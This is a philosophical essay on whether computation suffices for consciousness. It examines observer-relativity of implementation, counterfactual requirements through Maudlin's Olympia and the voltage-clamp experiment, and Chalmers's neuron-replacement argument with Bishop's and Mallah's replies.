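There is also a gap between premises 2 and 4. Nobody can describe a mountain as a volcano without the concept of a volcano, but volcanoes erupted before anybody had concepts. Similarly, a computation might exist independently of us even though its description depends on us.

This is close to the view of Mallah, who considers every computation that a system implements under any permitted mapping. Shagrir's gate computes both AND and OR, even if a person is interested in only one of them. Mallah's earlier paper, *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007), treats computation as a way of characterising the structure and function of any system that changes over time, and assigns the subject to the philosophy of mathematics.

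The cost is that a computationalist who accepts the whole set must also accept every mind that it implies. She may then want to count or weigh the implementations. (The website Reducing Suffering, for instance, suggests weighing interpretations partly by their simplicity.)

Observers might still get in at an earlier stage. As *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* makes explicit, any precise claim that a brain implements a computation has to start from a mathematical model of the brain, and somebody has to choose the model's variables. Ma and Kanai try to show that this choice is less arbitrary than the choice of a name. They separate three things that an investigator does:

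- She gives names to states, such as "1" or "middle C". The critics are right that these depend on the observer.
- She decides where the system ends, how to divide up its possible states, and which interventions to consider. Theory guides these choices, and experiments can show that they were bad ones.
- She finds the level of detail at which the system's own causes and effects are organised. Ma and Kanai think that, once she has made the other choices and settled on a measure, the system's behaviour fixes the answer.

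Shagrir's gate shows that we can be wrong about where to divide the voltages, though not about what to name the resulting ranges. If we divide them at 4 volts, two inputs of 3 volts both count as 0, but the output could be anywhere from 2.5 to 5 volts. It therefore counts sometimes as 0 and sometimes as 1, and there is no reliable rule. Dividing the voltages at 2.5 and 5 gives a reliable rule, and would do so even if we had never thought of it. This is a difficulty for Lerchner, who allows that physics can produce stable states but holds that every grouping of them into symbols is imposed from outside.

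### Ma and Kanai's two criteria

Ma and Kanai's position, intrinsic computational functionalism, needs a test for whether a computation belongs to a system's own organisation. They give two necessary conditions but say that the two together aren't sufficient for consciousness.

Condition C1 is that the property must still hold after any renaming of the system's states that leaves its behaviour unchanged, just as a triangle on a graph keeps its angles when we swap the x and y axes. Condition C2 is that the system's variables must constrain one another, and that this organisation must be visible in what happens when someone interferes with them.

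One of Ma and Kanai's cases is a Hopfield network, a set of connected nodes that settles into stored patterns. A tiny version has four nodes that take turns, each switching to whatever state most of the other three are in. It always settles with all four on or all four off. If we switch off one node when all are on, the others switch it back on at its next turn. If we switch off three, the fourth switches off too. Renaming the nodes changes none of this, so the network meets C1. The nodes constrain one another and respond to interference in a characteristic way, so it also meets C2. Nobody thinks it is conscious, and Ma and Kanai say it lacks other things that theories of consciousness require, such as a model of itself.

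Now suppose a lookup table lists the network's final state for each of the 16 possible starting states. Its entries don't constrain one another, so altering one leaves the other 15 unchanged. There is also no stage at which we could switch off a node and watch the rest restore it. The table therefore fails C2, even though its inputs and outputs match the network's.

Kanai and Ma learned how important C2 is from an earlier theory of their own, which identified a system's states by how the system would respond to every possible series of future inputs. Those states didn't depend on anyone's labels, but Kanai and Ma acknowledge that the theory couldn't distinguish a lookup table from a network with feedback if the two always behaved alike. They now require interventions on a system's internal parts. Independence from observers is therefore not enough for a good theory of consciousness, since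 behaviour is independent of observers too.

It is less clear what their approach implies about Shagrir's gate. They mention effective information as one measure for finding the right level of detail. It is the number of bits of information the output carries about the inputs when the inputs are set at random, with every value equally likely. This comes to about 0.99 bits if we treat the gate as having three values, and about 0.81 if we treat it as an AND gate or as an OR gate. The three-valued description, which is neither AND nor OR, therefore scores higher on this measure.

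If only the favoured description counted, a machine made of such gates would have at most one mind, which would remove the problem of extra minds. But Shagrir calls a similar rule ad hoc. It implies that a woman would no longer have a mind if some of her neurons turned out to have three stable states instead of two, even if she went on thinking and acting as before. Mallah's approach avoids this because the two-valued computation is still in the set. It seems we must either tolerate some extra minds or accept that whether the woman has a mind can depend on a detail that makes no difference to anything she does. The extra minds look easier to tolerate, at least while the only systems known to raise the problem are ones philosophers designed to raise it.

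Bishop and Nasuto, who side with Searle and Lerchner, would say that all of this still depends on an observer. They argue that physical facts alone don't determine how to individuate a system's states or where to draw its boundary, even on mechanistic accounts of computation. Ma and Kanai partly agree. They don't claim that a system selects its own boundary, and they accept that the choice of measure depends on what one takes consciousness to be. But scientists in every field choose variables, and we don't usually conclude that what they study depends on them. The choice of measure is a problem only if two equally good choices lead to different conclusions about whether something is conscious. That could happen, since different measures can favour different levels of detail, and a theory that allowed it would be unfinished.

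### Whether the theory needs more than structure

Swapping the names of a gate's states doesn't change its causal structure. Moving the cut from 5 volts to 2.5 picks out a different part of that structure, but that part was already there. So Searle's and Lerchner's arguments don't refute a computationalist who holds that the right causal structure is enough for consciousness. Chalmers (1994) already defined implementation in terms of causal structure in *On implementing a computation*. Ma and Kanai concede that some readers will want to keep the word "computation" for symbols that somebody interprets. Those readers can call the theory something else, but renaming it doesn't show that it is false.

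The arguments do threaten the view that a computation depends partly on what its states mean. Shagrir holds such a view in *The Nature of Physical Computation*. He thinks laptops and nervous systems compute partly because they have semantic properties. Stomachs and rocks have none, so on his view they don't compute. A computationalist about consciousness who agreed would have to explain where the meaning comes from without relying on a conscious interpreter. She might appeal to causal links between a brain and its surroundings, which Ma and Kanai allow as facts that don't depend on an interpreter, but then the computation inside the head would no longer be enough for consciousness.

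Lerchner also argues that structure isn't enough because a logic gate switches when its voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But a neuron also fires because its voltage crosses a threshold. If this shows that pain does nothing in a computer, it seems to show the same about a brain, unless pain is part of the brain's physical makeup in a way it couldn't be part of the computer's. Lerchner believes it is. He may be right, but that is a claim about what experience is made of, and it could be true even if every computation were an objective fact. Showing that one series of voltages can be read as a melody or as share prices doesn't support it.

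## Whether machinery that never runs can matter to consciousness

The counterfactual requirement makes what a system computes depend partly on what it would have done in states it never entered. But a headache at noon seems to depend on what is happening in the person's head at noon, and it is odd to suppose that it also depends on what would have happened there if things had been different.

If a computationalist drops the requirement, the triviality problem returns. Mallah points out that any row of motionless bits could then count as the output of any computation whose output has that length. If the computationalist keeps the requirement, whether a system is conscious can depend on parts that do nothing while the experience lasts. Gary Bartlett presents this as a dilemma in *Computational Theories of Conscious Experience* (2012). Campero and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Colin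 Klein, say it arises because what a system computes depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen.

### A machine called Olympia

Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, looks for "the laziest machine that can be conscious" if computationalism is true. He starts with Klara, a clockwork computer, and supposes that the particular program it runs on a particular tape suffices for a toothache. The tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. Klara reads a trough by lowering a float into it, and writes to it by filling or draining it.

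Maudlin then builds a second machine, Olympia, in five steps:

1. Write down which trough Klara visits at each step of the run, and whether it fills the trough, drains it or leaves it alone.
2. Rearrange the troughs in the order of the visits. If Klara returns to a trough, put another trough at the later place in the row and join the two with a pipe, so that they always hold the same bit.
3. Replace Klara with an arm that carries a hose and travels along the row once. Rods open the drains of the troughs that have to be emptied, and barriers cover those that must not be filled. In Maudlin's example, the arm drains the first trough, leaves the second alone and fills the third. It then fills the fourth, which is the first trough again, at the other end of a pipe.
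4. Fix a float in each trough at the water level that Klara found there. As the arm passes, it unlatches the float. If the water is at the expected level, the float stays where it is.
5. Beside each trough, put a complete copy of Klara in the state that Klara had reached at that step, with a block of wood jamming its gears. Run a chain from the float to the block. If the float moves, the chain pulls the block out, the copy carries on with the program from there, and another chain stops the arm. (One more copy takes over if the arm reaches the end of the row.)

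After step 3, nothing is running the program. Like a music box, the arm goes through fixed movements, and it would make them whatever the troughs contained. The floats and copies added in the last two steps make up for this. If any trough holds something different, a working copy of Klara takes over at the point where the arm would have gone wrong. Maudlin counts Olympia as being in a given state of the program if a running copy is in that state, or if the arm is over a trough where Klara was in it. With states defined this way, Olympia makes the right transitions for every possible tape and so meets the counterfactual requirement.

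On the original tape, however, no float moves and no copy starts. The arm travels along the row and trips the latches, and everything else that happens also happened at step 3.

Maudlin adds two variations. In one, a thin piece of metal hangs between the gears of each copy without touching them. If a chain pulled out the wooden block, the gears would jam on the metal, so Olympia no longer runs the program. In the other, the chains slowly rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. Either way, a computationalist apparently must say that the toothache is gone, although the arm moves and the water flows exactly as before.

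### Three claims that conflict

Maudlin uses Olympia to show that three claims can't all be true:

- Sufficiency: anything that runs the right program on the right tape has the experience.
- Necessity: anything that has the experience performs some non-trivial computation.
- Supervenience: two systems that go through the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences, if any, during that period.

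The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache. The third implies that the arm has one even without the copies, because removing them changes nothing that happens. But the second implies that the arm alone can't have one, because nothing it does on its own counts as computation.

Computationalism, as defined at the outset, includes only the first claim. A computationalist could therefore drop the second and say that the arm does have a toothache. But Maudlin's construction works for any program and any finite run, so if a computer could have an experience, a sweeping arm could have it too, without responding to anything. The arm does more than Putnam's rock, since it has to fill and drain real troughs in the right order. Still, if a fixed sequence of movements is enough for a toothache, we have little reason to think that computation has anything to do with it.

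Most of the dispute is therefore about the third claim. Maudlin supports it with the example of a pinball machine in which a ball, launched exactly the same way each time, always follows the same path. If we remove some pins that the ball never touches, a different launch might have a different result, but the usual launch still sends the ball along its old path, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way.

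He also imagines two recordings of a person's brain in which the same neurons fire at the same times. After the first recording, somebody cut a connection between neurons that were silent in both. Any neuroscientist would infer that the person had the same experience twice. Maudlin thinks a computationalist has to allow that the person may have been unconscious the second time.

Maudlin objects only to the idea that running a program is enough for consciousness, whether or not the parts that make it a program take part in what happens. His argument doesn't rely on the intuition that water troughs are the wrong sort of thing to be conscious, which he says he can't think of any reason to trust. He leaves it open that a silicon or hydraulic brain might have toothaches.

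The third claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it seems. Campero and colleagues report Klein's observation that anaesthetics presumably block mechanisms that would otherwise have been active, not ones that would have stayed idle. This shows that stopping active neurons can abolish experience, which computationalists also expect. It doesn't test the effect of disabling only idle neurons.

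### Whether the input has to do something

Some critics reply that Olympia doesn't compute at all. Barnes (1991) argues in *The Causal History of Computational Activity* that a computation's input has to be an active cause of the computing. Olympia's arm passes over the water, but the water doesn't move it. Hardcastle (1993) also objects, in *Conscious Computations*, that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations.

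On Barnes's view, Olympia has no toothache with or without the copies, so Maudlin's three claims no longer conflict. The view may also avoid both sides of the dilemma. Motionless bits don't compute anything because none of them acts on any other, and this reason doesn't depend on what would have happened in other circumstances. Maudlin prefers a theory of this sort. He thinks functionalism should be about the causes that actually produce behaviour, and that computationalism went wrong by replacing them with mere possibilities.

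Inactive parts make it hard to define an active cause. Campero and colleagues note that an artificial neuron that doesn't fire still carries information. A brain cell can fire because another cell, which would have inhibited it, stayed silent. If the silent cell counts as an active cause, it is hard to see why a motionless float shouldn't, since the arm keeps moving only because no float has triggered the machinery that would stop it. If the silent cell doesn't count, the brain's own computation has gaps. Anyone who relies on active causes therefore needs a definition that includes silent neurons but excludes motionless floats.

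Mallah's past rule suggests another reason for excluding Olympia, although he doesn't use it this way. If the arm is over the tenth trough and still moving, the first nine floats must have stayed still, so anyone who sees the arm can work out what Klara found in each of those troughs. The program's current state wouldn't usually reveal that. But some genuine implementations break the rule too, so breaking it doesn't prove that Olympia should be excluded.

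An engineer could also get round the rule by building Olympia gate by gate. Take an ordinary circuit and attach to each output wire a device that supplies the voltage recorded on an earlier run. Leave the real gate behind it, ready to take over if the inputs ever differ from the recorded ones. Each wire then carries a single bit and reveals nothing more, but on the recorded run all the real gates are idle. (Bishop proposed a similar component-by-component replacement for a brain.)

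Kanai and Ma accept Olympia as an objection to what they call naive computationalism. But their own account still depends on events that may never happen, because it identifies a system's organisation by how its parts would respond to every relevant intervention. They can reject Olympia for having the wrong parts, but not by claiming that events that never happen are irrelevant.

### Playing a brain back to itself

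Olympia is so strange that a computationalist may be willing to deny that it is conscious. Later thought experiments start with an ordinary brain, or an ordinary simulation of one, and remove only its capacity to do anything other than what it actually does.

Mark Muhlestein describes one in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness* (2013). A computer emulates the brain of a volunteer called Woody in enough detail that the emulation reports normal experiences. It takes its random numbers from a stored table, so with the same inputs it always does the same thing. Muhlestein runs it on an enormous grid of identical cells, each of which has a lamp, some light detectors and a small logic unit. A cell turns its lamp on or off according to its own state and how many of its eight neighbours' lamps are lit. (The rules are those of the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which can carry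 out any computation if the grid is large enough.)

The experimenters give Woody the smell of roses and film the lamps. They then reset the grid, give it the same inputs and project the film onto it as it runs. The projected light falls exactly where the lamps are already lit, so the run goes as before and Woody again reports smelling a rose. But where the film shows a lit lamp, the neighbouring cells would now detect light even if the lamp were off. With any other input, the projection would soon disrupt the computation. If consciousness requires the right counterfactuals, Woody seems to have stopped being conscious when the experimenters switched on the projector.

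Muhlestein then adds a device that checks the inputs and switches off the projector if they differ from the originals. The counterfactuals are right again, so presumably the smell comes back, although the device never acts. He also considers having the experimenters merely promise to switch off the projector before they change the inputs. Woody would then seem to be conscious only to the extent that they keep their promises.

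The Conscious Entities blog post *a new light on computation* (2012) suggests replying that what matters is whether each state causes the next in the right way, and that a second cause that would have had the same effect doesn't change this. This is Barnes's idea again, and it works better here than it does for Olympia because Woody's lamps and detectors are all working. But the projector does change something physical by adding light to the grid.

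### The five-neuron experiment

The neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum removed even that difference. Their work began with a thought experiment in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (2022). Researchers record every neuron in a woman's brain while she sees a green light and presses a button to report it. Then they force every neuron to repeat its recorded activity. They continue the playback as they block all the connections between neurons and then cut out the visual cortex. She presses the button throughout. If the firing of neurons causes the experience, she should see green throughout, and she should still see it if they scattered her neurons across the world.

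A computationalist can object at the first step. In this version, the playback overrides the neurons' effects on one another, so they no longer carry out the brain's computation. Maudlin had made the same point about Arnold Zuboff's *The Story of a Brain*, the older story that inspired the experiment. If neuron B fires on cue whatever neuron A does, A no longer affects whether B fires.

In *Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), Gidon, Aru and Larkum designed a playback that leaves the links working. They tried it on a computer simulation of a visual system with a light sensor, two input nodes and five cortical neurons. The input nodes stand for the part of the brain that relays signals from the eyes. The neurons form a ring, and each receives signals from the three before it. Green light activates both input nodes, and all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activates only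 one node, which makes a single neuron fire.

The researchers recorded each neuron's voltage under green light. They then attached a simulated voltage clamp, a standard laboratory instrument that measures a neuron's voltage, compares it with a target and injects the current needed to remove any difference. The targets were the recorded voltages.

| Light shown | Clamp | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire | Would another colour change the firing? |
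|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | off | none | all five | yes |
| Red | off | none | one | yes |
| None | on | stands in for both input nodes | all five | no |
| Red | on | stands in for the missing node | all five | no |
| Green | on | none | all five | no |

In the first and last rows, the same light produces the same voltages, and the neurons affect one another in the same way. The clamp injects no current in either row, because it is off in the first and has nothing to correct in the last. But in the last row the network can't behave differently, since the clamp would cancel any departure from the recording. Gidon and colleagues therefore call the clamp a counterfactual eraser. They argue that if the network's computation is what makes it conscious of green, then switching on a clamp that injects no current can change or abolish the experience.

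They compare it with a thought experiment from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A man decides to do something wrong, unaware that a device in his brain would have forced him to do it if he had wavered. He doesn't waver, so the device never intervenes. Frankfurt concluded that the man is responsible even though he couldn't have done otherwise, because he acted on his own decision.

The simulation adds a little to the thought experiment. It shows that the set-up is coherent and that a familiar instrument could do the job. It also makes clear what the instrument does in each case, which verbal descriptions of idle machinery often leave vague. But no simulation was needed to show that the clamp injects nothing when the stimulus matches the recording, because that follows from what a clamp is, provided that the network does exactly the same thing twice. The simulation also provides no evidence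 about experience. Five simulated neurons aren't a plausible subject of experience, and Gidon and colleagues invite readers to substitute whatever computation they think suffices for consciousness.

A living brain's activity would also never match the recording exactly, even under the same light, because its neurons are noisy. Gidon and colleagues say the clamp could cancel the new noise and restore the recorded noise. Even if it could, it would then be injecting current all the time, and the paradox depends on its injecting none. The version of the argument without injected current therefore applies to a system that repeats itself perfectly, such as a digital computer.

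The argument affects integrated information theory as well as computationalism. That theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's power to affect itself, and it also looks at all the states a system could enter. On that theory, too, the idle clamp reduces consciousness, and a brain could be conscious with all its neurons silent. Gidon and colleagues say this is no formal problem for the theory, because the theory is about what a system is, and the clamp changes that. They themselves suggest that experience may depend on "natural counterfactuals", such as how living tissue would react to a change of temperature. But these also concern things that may never happen. Anyone who accepts that they matter to experience has given up the principle that only actual events matter, and needs another reason to exclude the counterfactuals of computation.

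### Idle parts and outside monitors

Mallah makes three replies on behalf of computationalism, though he doesn't claim they prove that idle parts matter. Nobody can verify that any system other than their own brain is conscious, so he sets one intuition against another. Critics find it incredible that unused machinery should matter to consciousness, while computationalists find it natural that if-then relationships and feedback loops should, and these can depend on idle parts.

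His first reply is that an idle part still has properties. A blocked gear obeys the laws of motion even when the forces on it cancel, and because of those laws it would turn if somebody removed the block. This is true, and it corrects the impression that Olympia's copies might as well not be there. But the same is true of the metal that would jam the gears and of the unused pins in the pinball machine. Maudlin could accept all of this and still ask why a toothache now should depend on what a gear would do. He already grants that a slack chain can carry information without any physical process running along it, and denies only that experience depends on that kind of information.

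The second reply is stronger. Mallah imagines a computer in a "straightjacket", where an outside monitor has a list of the states the computer should pass through and will correct any departure from it. The computer never departs from the list, so the monitor never intervenes. Mallah suggests leaving the monitor out of the mapping and treating its actions as a fixed series of inputs, which in this run consists of doing nothing. The rest is an ordinary computer that implements the ordinary computation.

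The voltage clamp can be treated the same way. Each neuron has one extra input, the current from the clamp, and in the last row of the table that current is zero throughout. If the current is held at zero and the light is changed to red, only one neuron fires, as it should. So the network still has the right counterfactuals, and only the larger system of network and clamp lacks them. Computationalism doesn't require everything attached to a conscious system to implement the computation too.

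Gidon and colleagues consider the objection that the clamp is external. They answer that its location makes no difference, because the clamp changes the functional organisation, as showing the network a red light would reveal. But this test lets the clamp respond to the light, so it again concerns the larger system that includes the clamp. They also consider a subject whose glasses turn every colour green. She can't see red either, but they accept that the glasses leave her computation intact, because the glasses only restrict what reaches it. Since the clamp's current similarly reaches each neuron from outside, it seems arbitrary to count an idle clamp as part of the mind but not the glasses.

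Mallah fixes some inputs, but not enough for Bishop's argument to apply. Bishop fixed all of a robot's inputs and its starting state, so that only one series of states was possible, and then matched that series to a rock's states. Mallah fixes only what the monitor does. The computer's other inputs and its internal states can still vary, and it has to respond correctly to all of them.

The reply is harder to apply to Woody. The projector contributes a bright pattern of light rather than nothing, and if we hold that pattern fixed and change the inputs, the computation still breaks down. A computationalist could say that Woody's experience changes when the projector comes on, since the projector physically affects the grid, or could return to the reply about active causes. Muhlestein's input checker raises the problem again, because it restores the counterfactuals without acting.

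### How closely related is close enough

Mallah's third reply concerns what he calls a "derail-able computation", which proceeds normally for some inputs but halts for others, as a computer might if certain states blew a fuse. It differs from a computation that never halts, but Mallah suggests that the two may be so closely related that they give rise to the same experience on a run where no fuse blows.

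Cutting one connection between silent neurons changes what the brain computes, but only slightly. A computationalist could therefore answer Maudlin's case of the two brain recordings by saying that both computations suffice for the same experience, since computationalism doesn't require that only one computation suffice for each experience.

Mallah recognizes that the leniency has to stop somewhere, and gives an example. One row of switches holds an input, such as 17 in binary, and another row holds an output that never changes unless somebody adjusts it. An output switch has always been in the position that means "prime", so the output happens to be correct for this input. A man called Bob could read the input and set the output himself, but he isn't going to come by. Somebody now claims that the switches test for primes, because the output will be right if the input is 17 or if Bob comes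 by and sets it.

If we may treat a monitor's inaction as a fixed input, it seems we could treat Bob's absence the same way. Mallah replies that the resulting computation is trivial, because any bits anywhere could count as the output. The contrast with the monitor suggests a more general test, which is to remove the outsider and see what the remaining parts can do. The computer still works without the monitor, and the network still responds to colours without the clamp. Without Bob, only two rows of switches remain, and they have no effect on each other, so Bob would have had to do any computing himself.

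Mallah doesn't need the notion of a closely related computation for outside monitors, then, because the remaining part implements the original computation once we fix the monitor's input at zero. This seems to fully answer the five-neuron experiment.

This doesn't answer Olympia. Without the idle copies, the arm's motion doesn't depend on the water, just as the output switch's position doesn't depend on the input. With the copies, Olympia resembles the switches with a reliable Bob, who comes whenever the input is different and otherwise stays at home. Such a system would meet the counterfactual requirement, so a computationalist who accepts Olympia has to say that an experience can depend on Bob's readiness to come, even on a day when he stays at home.

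In the case of the derailable computation, the argument depends on the phrase "closely related", which isn't precise enough. Suppose a program has 20 points at which it can go one of two ways, which gives 1,048,576 possible runs. Each time we fit a fuse that halts the machine if it goes one of the two ways at one of these points, we halve the number of runs it can complete. With one fuse, the machine looks closely related to the original, but with 20 it can complete only one run and halts if anything else happens, which makes it hardly different from Maudlin's arm with an emergency stop. Every machine in the series does exactly the same thing on the run that remains.

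Mallah gives no measure of closeness, so we can't tell where in this series the experience ends. It might fade gradually as we add fuses, but then it would fade without any change in what the machine does, which Maudlin finds unbelievable. Saying that two computations are close enough to share an experience only restates the question. To answer it, a theory would have to specify which computations suffice for a toothache, so that we could check whether the machine with ten fuses still implements one of them. No computationalist has such a list, and we can't derive one from the general claim that some computations give rise to experience.

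## What replacing neurons could show

Like Maudlin, Chalmers finds it hard to believe that an experience could fade without any change in what a system does, at least when the subject is rational. He uses this to argue for computationalism. Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons in a brain with silicon chips, one at a time, without changing how the brain worked. If experience can't fade unnoticed, it should survive the whole operation, which would mean it doesn't depend on what the brain is made of.

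### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers defends the principle that any system with the same fine-grained functional organisation as a conscious one has the same experiences. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine how the system would behave in any situation. He assumes that describing a brain neuron by neuron is detailed enough.

To see what follows if the principle is false, he imagines a silicon copy of himself, called Robot, that works exactly as he does but feels nothing. Surgeons could get from him to Robot in small steps by replacing his neurons with chips. The first chip has sensors that pick up the electrical and chemical signals its neuron would have received. It calculates how the neuron would have responded and sends out the same signals. Once the surgeons have replaced two neighbouring neurons, the two chips can communicate directly. The surgeons continue until no neurons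 are left.

Mallah sets out the assumptions behind this argument, roughly as follows:

1. After each replacement, the rest of the brain works as it did before.
2. The person can't notice any change in her experience.
3. If she can't notice a change, her experience hasn't changed or faded.
4. Experience doesn't suddenly vanish when the number of chips reaches some threshold.

It follows that the person with the silicon brain has the same experiences as before. The argument needs assumption 4 because if someone's experience vanished all at once, there would be no conscious person left to be wrong about it. Chalmers defends this assumption by pointing out that if replacing one neuron could make experience vanish, we could turn a person's whole visual field off and on by switching between the neuron and its chip. Any threshold would also be arbitrary, and he knows of no other law of nature with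 such a jump.

The argument depends mostly on assumption 3. Chalmers defends it by imagining Joe, who is halfway through the replacement and watching a basketball game. If experience fades, Joe sees pale pink where Chalmers would see bright red, and has a faint twinge where Chalmers would have a throbbing headache. But Joe still praises the bright uniforms and complains about his head. He reasons as well as anyone, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Chalmers admits this is conceivable but thinks it very unlikely, because the rational people we know can usually tell what their own experience is like.

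Searle rejects assumption 2. He imagines that the patient realises she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in her head could produce her horror, because her remaining neurons are doing what they would have done without the chips, and Searle surely wouldn't attribute the horror to the chips.

Some real people are badly wrong about their experience. Patients with Anton syndrome, for example, have gone blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers says that their reasoning, unlike Joe's, is impaired. As Mogensen reports, the philosopher Ned Block objects that if Joe's experience has faded, the processes he uses to examine it are failing badly, which sounds like an impairment. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because Joe functions as Chalmers does, but they disagree about whether function is all that matters.

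Mogensen looks for an alternative to both fading and sudden loss. Suppose somebody replaces the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold, a tiny piece at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, if an experience is a pattern of activity in brain tissue, there may be no fact about whether Joe still has the original vivid experience, although he certainly doesn't have a paler one. This avoids the conclusion that Joe is conscious but mistaken about his own experience. But it implies that there can be no fact about whether someone is conscious, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to believe.

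### Bishop's reversal

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) uses the same reasoning against computationalism. He starts with a robot whose program reproduces the functional organisation of a conscious brain. The robot looks at a red square throughout and keeps reporting its colour. At each branch in the program, Bishop deletes the path the robot doesn't take on this run. After enough deletions, the program can follow only one series of steps, which a Putnam-style mapping can match to the states of a rock.

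The robot says "red" throughout. If its experience faded, deleting code that never ran must have caused the change. Bishop finds this unbelievable, so he concludes that if the original robot saw red, the stripped-down robot and the rock do too.

Mallah applies the argument to a brain. Instead of chips that respond correctly to any input, surgeons put in devices that each play a fixed series of outputs, which happens to be correct for the inputs that actually occur. Assumptions 1 to 4 seem as plausible here as they did for the chips. If they are true, experience survives without the right counterfactuals, and computationalists can no longer use the counterfactual requirement to exclude false implementations. They also can't treat these devices like the idle clamp in the five-neuron experiment, because the network there still worked without the clamp, while these devices have replaced the parts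 that did the computing.

In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah quotes a reply from Chalmers's website. Chalmers says that removing the unused transitions plausibly destroys the robot's beliefs as well as its experience. The robot would then have no beliefs about what it sees, so it wouldn't be mistaken.

Bishop tried to show that losing sensitivity to input makes no difference to experience. Suppose a fault in the robot's camera system leaves a picture of a red square permanently in its image memory. The robot will now say "red" whatever is in front of it, but its program is unchanged and receives the same numbers as it did when it saw a real red square, so its experience should be the same too. This is true, but it doesn't help Bishop much, because the program would still respond correctly if the numbers in the memory changed, and computationalists care about that kind of sensitivity.

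Mallah finds two other weaknesses in Chalmers's reply. First, surgeons could replace the visual parts of a person's brain with playback devices without changing the parts that form beliefs about experience, and she would still believe that she saw red. Second, if the reply works, an opponent of computationalism could also use it against Chalmers's original argument, by saying that silicon chips gradually destroy a person's beliefs while preserving her behaviour.

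### Taking parts away

Mallah concludes that computationalists must reject one of the four assumptions. Denying that the rest of the brain works as before doesn't help, because Bishop could start with an artificial brain in which it does. Denying that the person can't notice a change would mean that her mind can notice things without any difference in her brain. And Mallah thinks few people would accept a sudden loss, since brains vary so much. That leaves computationalists to reject assumption 3, that a change nobody can notice isn't a change in experience.

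To show that it is false, he imagines removing parts of the brain without replacing them. The neurons next to the gap still receive exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. This would take extraordinary luck in a living brain, but engineers could calculate the signals in advance for an artificial brain whose workings are predictable. The rest of the brain therefore does just what it would have done if nothing were missing.

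Mallah gives the example of someone adding 23 and 45 in her head. Her whole brain works out that the answer is 68 and that there was nothing to carry. If the parts that add the units are removed, the rest of the brain still receives the signal that there was nothing to carry, and it works out that two tens and four tens make six tens. It cannot detect that half of the sum is missing. Likewise, if the visual system is removed but the parts that form beliefs about experience remain, the person will believe that she is seeing.

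As the removal continues, her experience can't stay the same, because a few leftover neurons are too simple to have it. Mallah thinks it also can't vanish suddenly. So it must shrink one part at a time, and she can't notice the change at any stage.

If we fill the gap with a device that sends the same signals but contributes nothing to experience, the remaining neurons are in exactly the same situation, so they should support the same partial experience. A computationalist can make this argument about Bishop's playback devices, and a biological naturalist can make it about Chalmers's chips.

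| What replaces the missing neurons | Experience, for a computationalist who follows Mallah | Experience, for a biological naturalist | What the person says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips that respond correctly to any input | stays the same | shrinks | nothing has changed |
| Devices that play fixed outputs | shrinks | shrinks | nothing has changed |
| Nothing, but the right signals still arrive | shrinks | shrinks | nothing has changed, until the parts that produce speech go |

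### What the partial brain does not settle

Mallah's argument shows that experience could change without the subject noticing, but not that this happens when surgeons replace neurons with good silicon chips. We know that the partial brain has lost something because we removed it, but Chalmers and his opponents disagree about whether anything is lost when chips replace neurons.

Chalmers could also reply that a partial brain is not a healthy, rational subject. He claimed only that *unimpaired* subjects aren't massively mistaken, and a brain without a visual system is impaired. Mallah would answer by filling the gap with an inert device, so that the whole head functions normally on that run. But whether a device is inert depends on one's theory. Computationalists have a reason to call the playback devices inert, since they don't respond to anything, but they have no such reason to call the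 chips inert. So we can't tell whether Joe is an unimpaired subject until we know whether his chips support experience, which is what the argument was supposed to establish.

Mallah also assumes that part of a brain can have part of an experience. Mogensen considers a holistic view on which it can't, because neurons such as those that encode sounds contribute to experience only as part of a pattern of activity across the whole brain. If the visual parts disappeared, the person wouldn't keep her hearing and her headache. She might have no experience at all, in which case there would be no subject to be mistaken, and the partial brain wouldn't be a counterexample to Chalmers's claim about rational subjects. But this wouldn't save Chalmers's argument, because the holistic view is one of the two assumptions, along with vagueness, that Mogensen uses to escape it.

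Computationalists can therefore answer Bishop, but they can't keep using assumption 3 against biological naturalists. Mallah accepts this loss but thinks there is some compensation, because the idea that the mind is a good judge of its own experience also makes experience seem hard to explain by computation. He adds that we are poor judges in ordinary life too. For example, we rarely notice that we see much more detail at the centre of our vision than at the edges.

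Chalmers never claimed to have a proof. His remaining support is the observation that sane, attentive people seldom seem to be badly wrong about bright colours or headaches. But all of those people have brains made of neurons, so their reliability is weak evidence about somebody whose brain is half silicon.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed using gradual replacement as a real test of whether a material can support consciousness. Surgeons would replace a person's neurons piece by piece with chips made of the material, checking along the way whether the person had lost any experience.

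A computationalist predicts that the patient will lose nothing, provided that the chips do everything the neurons did, and that she will say so. A biological naturalist predicts that she will lose experience. But he must also predict that she will report no loss, because perfect chips send the usual signals to the neurons and muscles that produce her speech. Her report changes the odds in favour of computationalism by this factor:

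P(she reports no loss | computationalism) ÷ P(she reports no loss | biological naturalism)

If the chips are perfect, both probabilities are 1, so the odds stay where they were.

Chalmers describes a quicker version, in which surgeons install a silicon copy of one of his brain circuits next to the original, with a switch between them. If silicon produced blue experiences where neurons produced red ones, an apple would change colour for him every time someone flipped the switch, and he wouldn't notice. He thinks this is absurd. He sees no point in doing the experiment, since we already know he would report a constant red, though he says the report would leave him more convinced than ever. But if his opponents predict the same report, it shouldn't change either side's view.

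David Udell and Eric Schwitzgebel make a related criticism of the chip test. The people who need the test doubt that silicon can be conscious. They don't trust a person with a wholly silicon brain who says she is conscious, so it is unclear why they should trust her when her brain is half silicon. She may only seem to introspect if introspection requires real experience, and if it doesn't, she may introspect and still be wrong about whether she is conscious.

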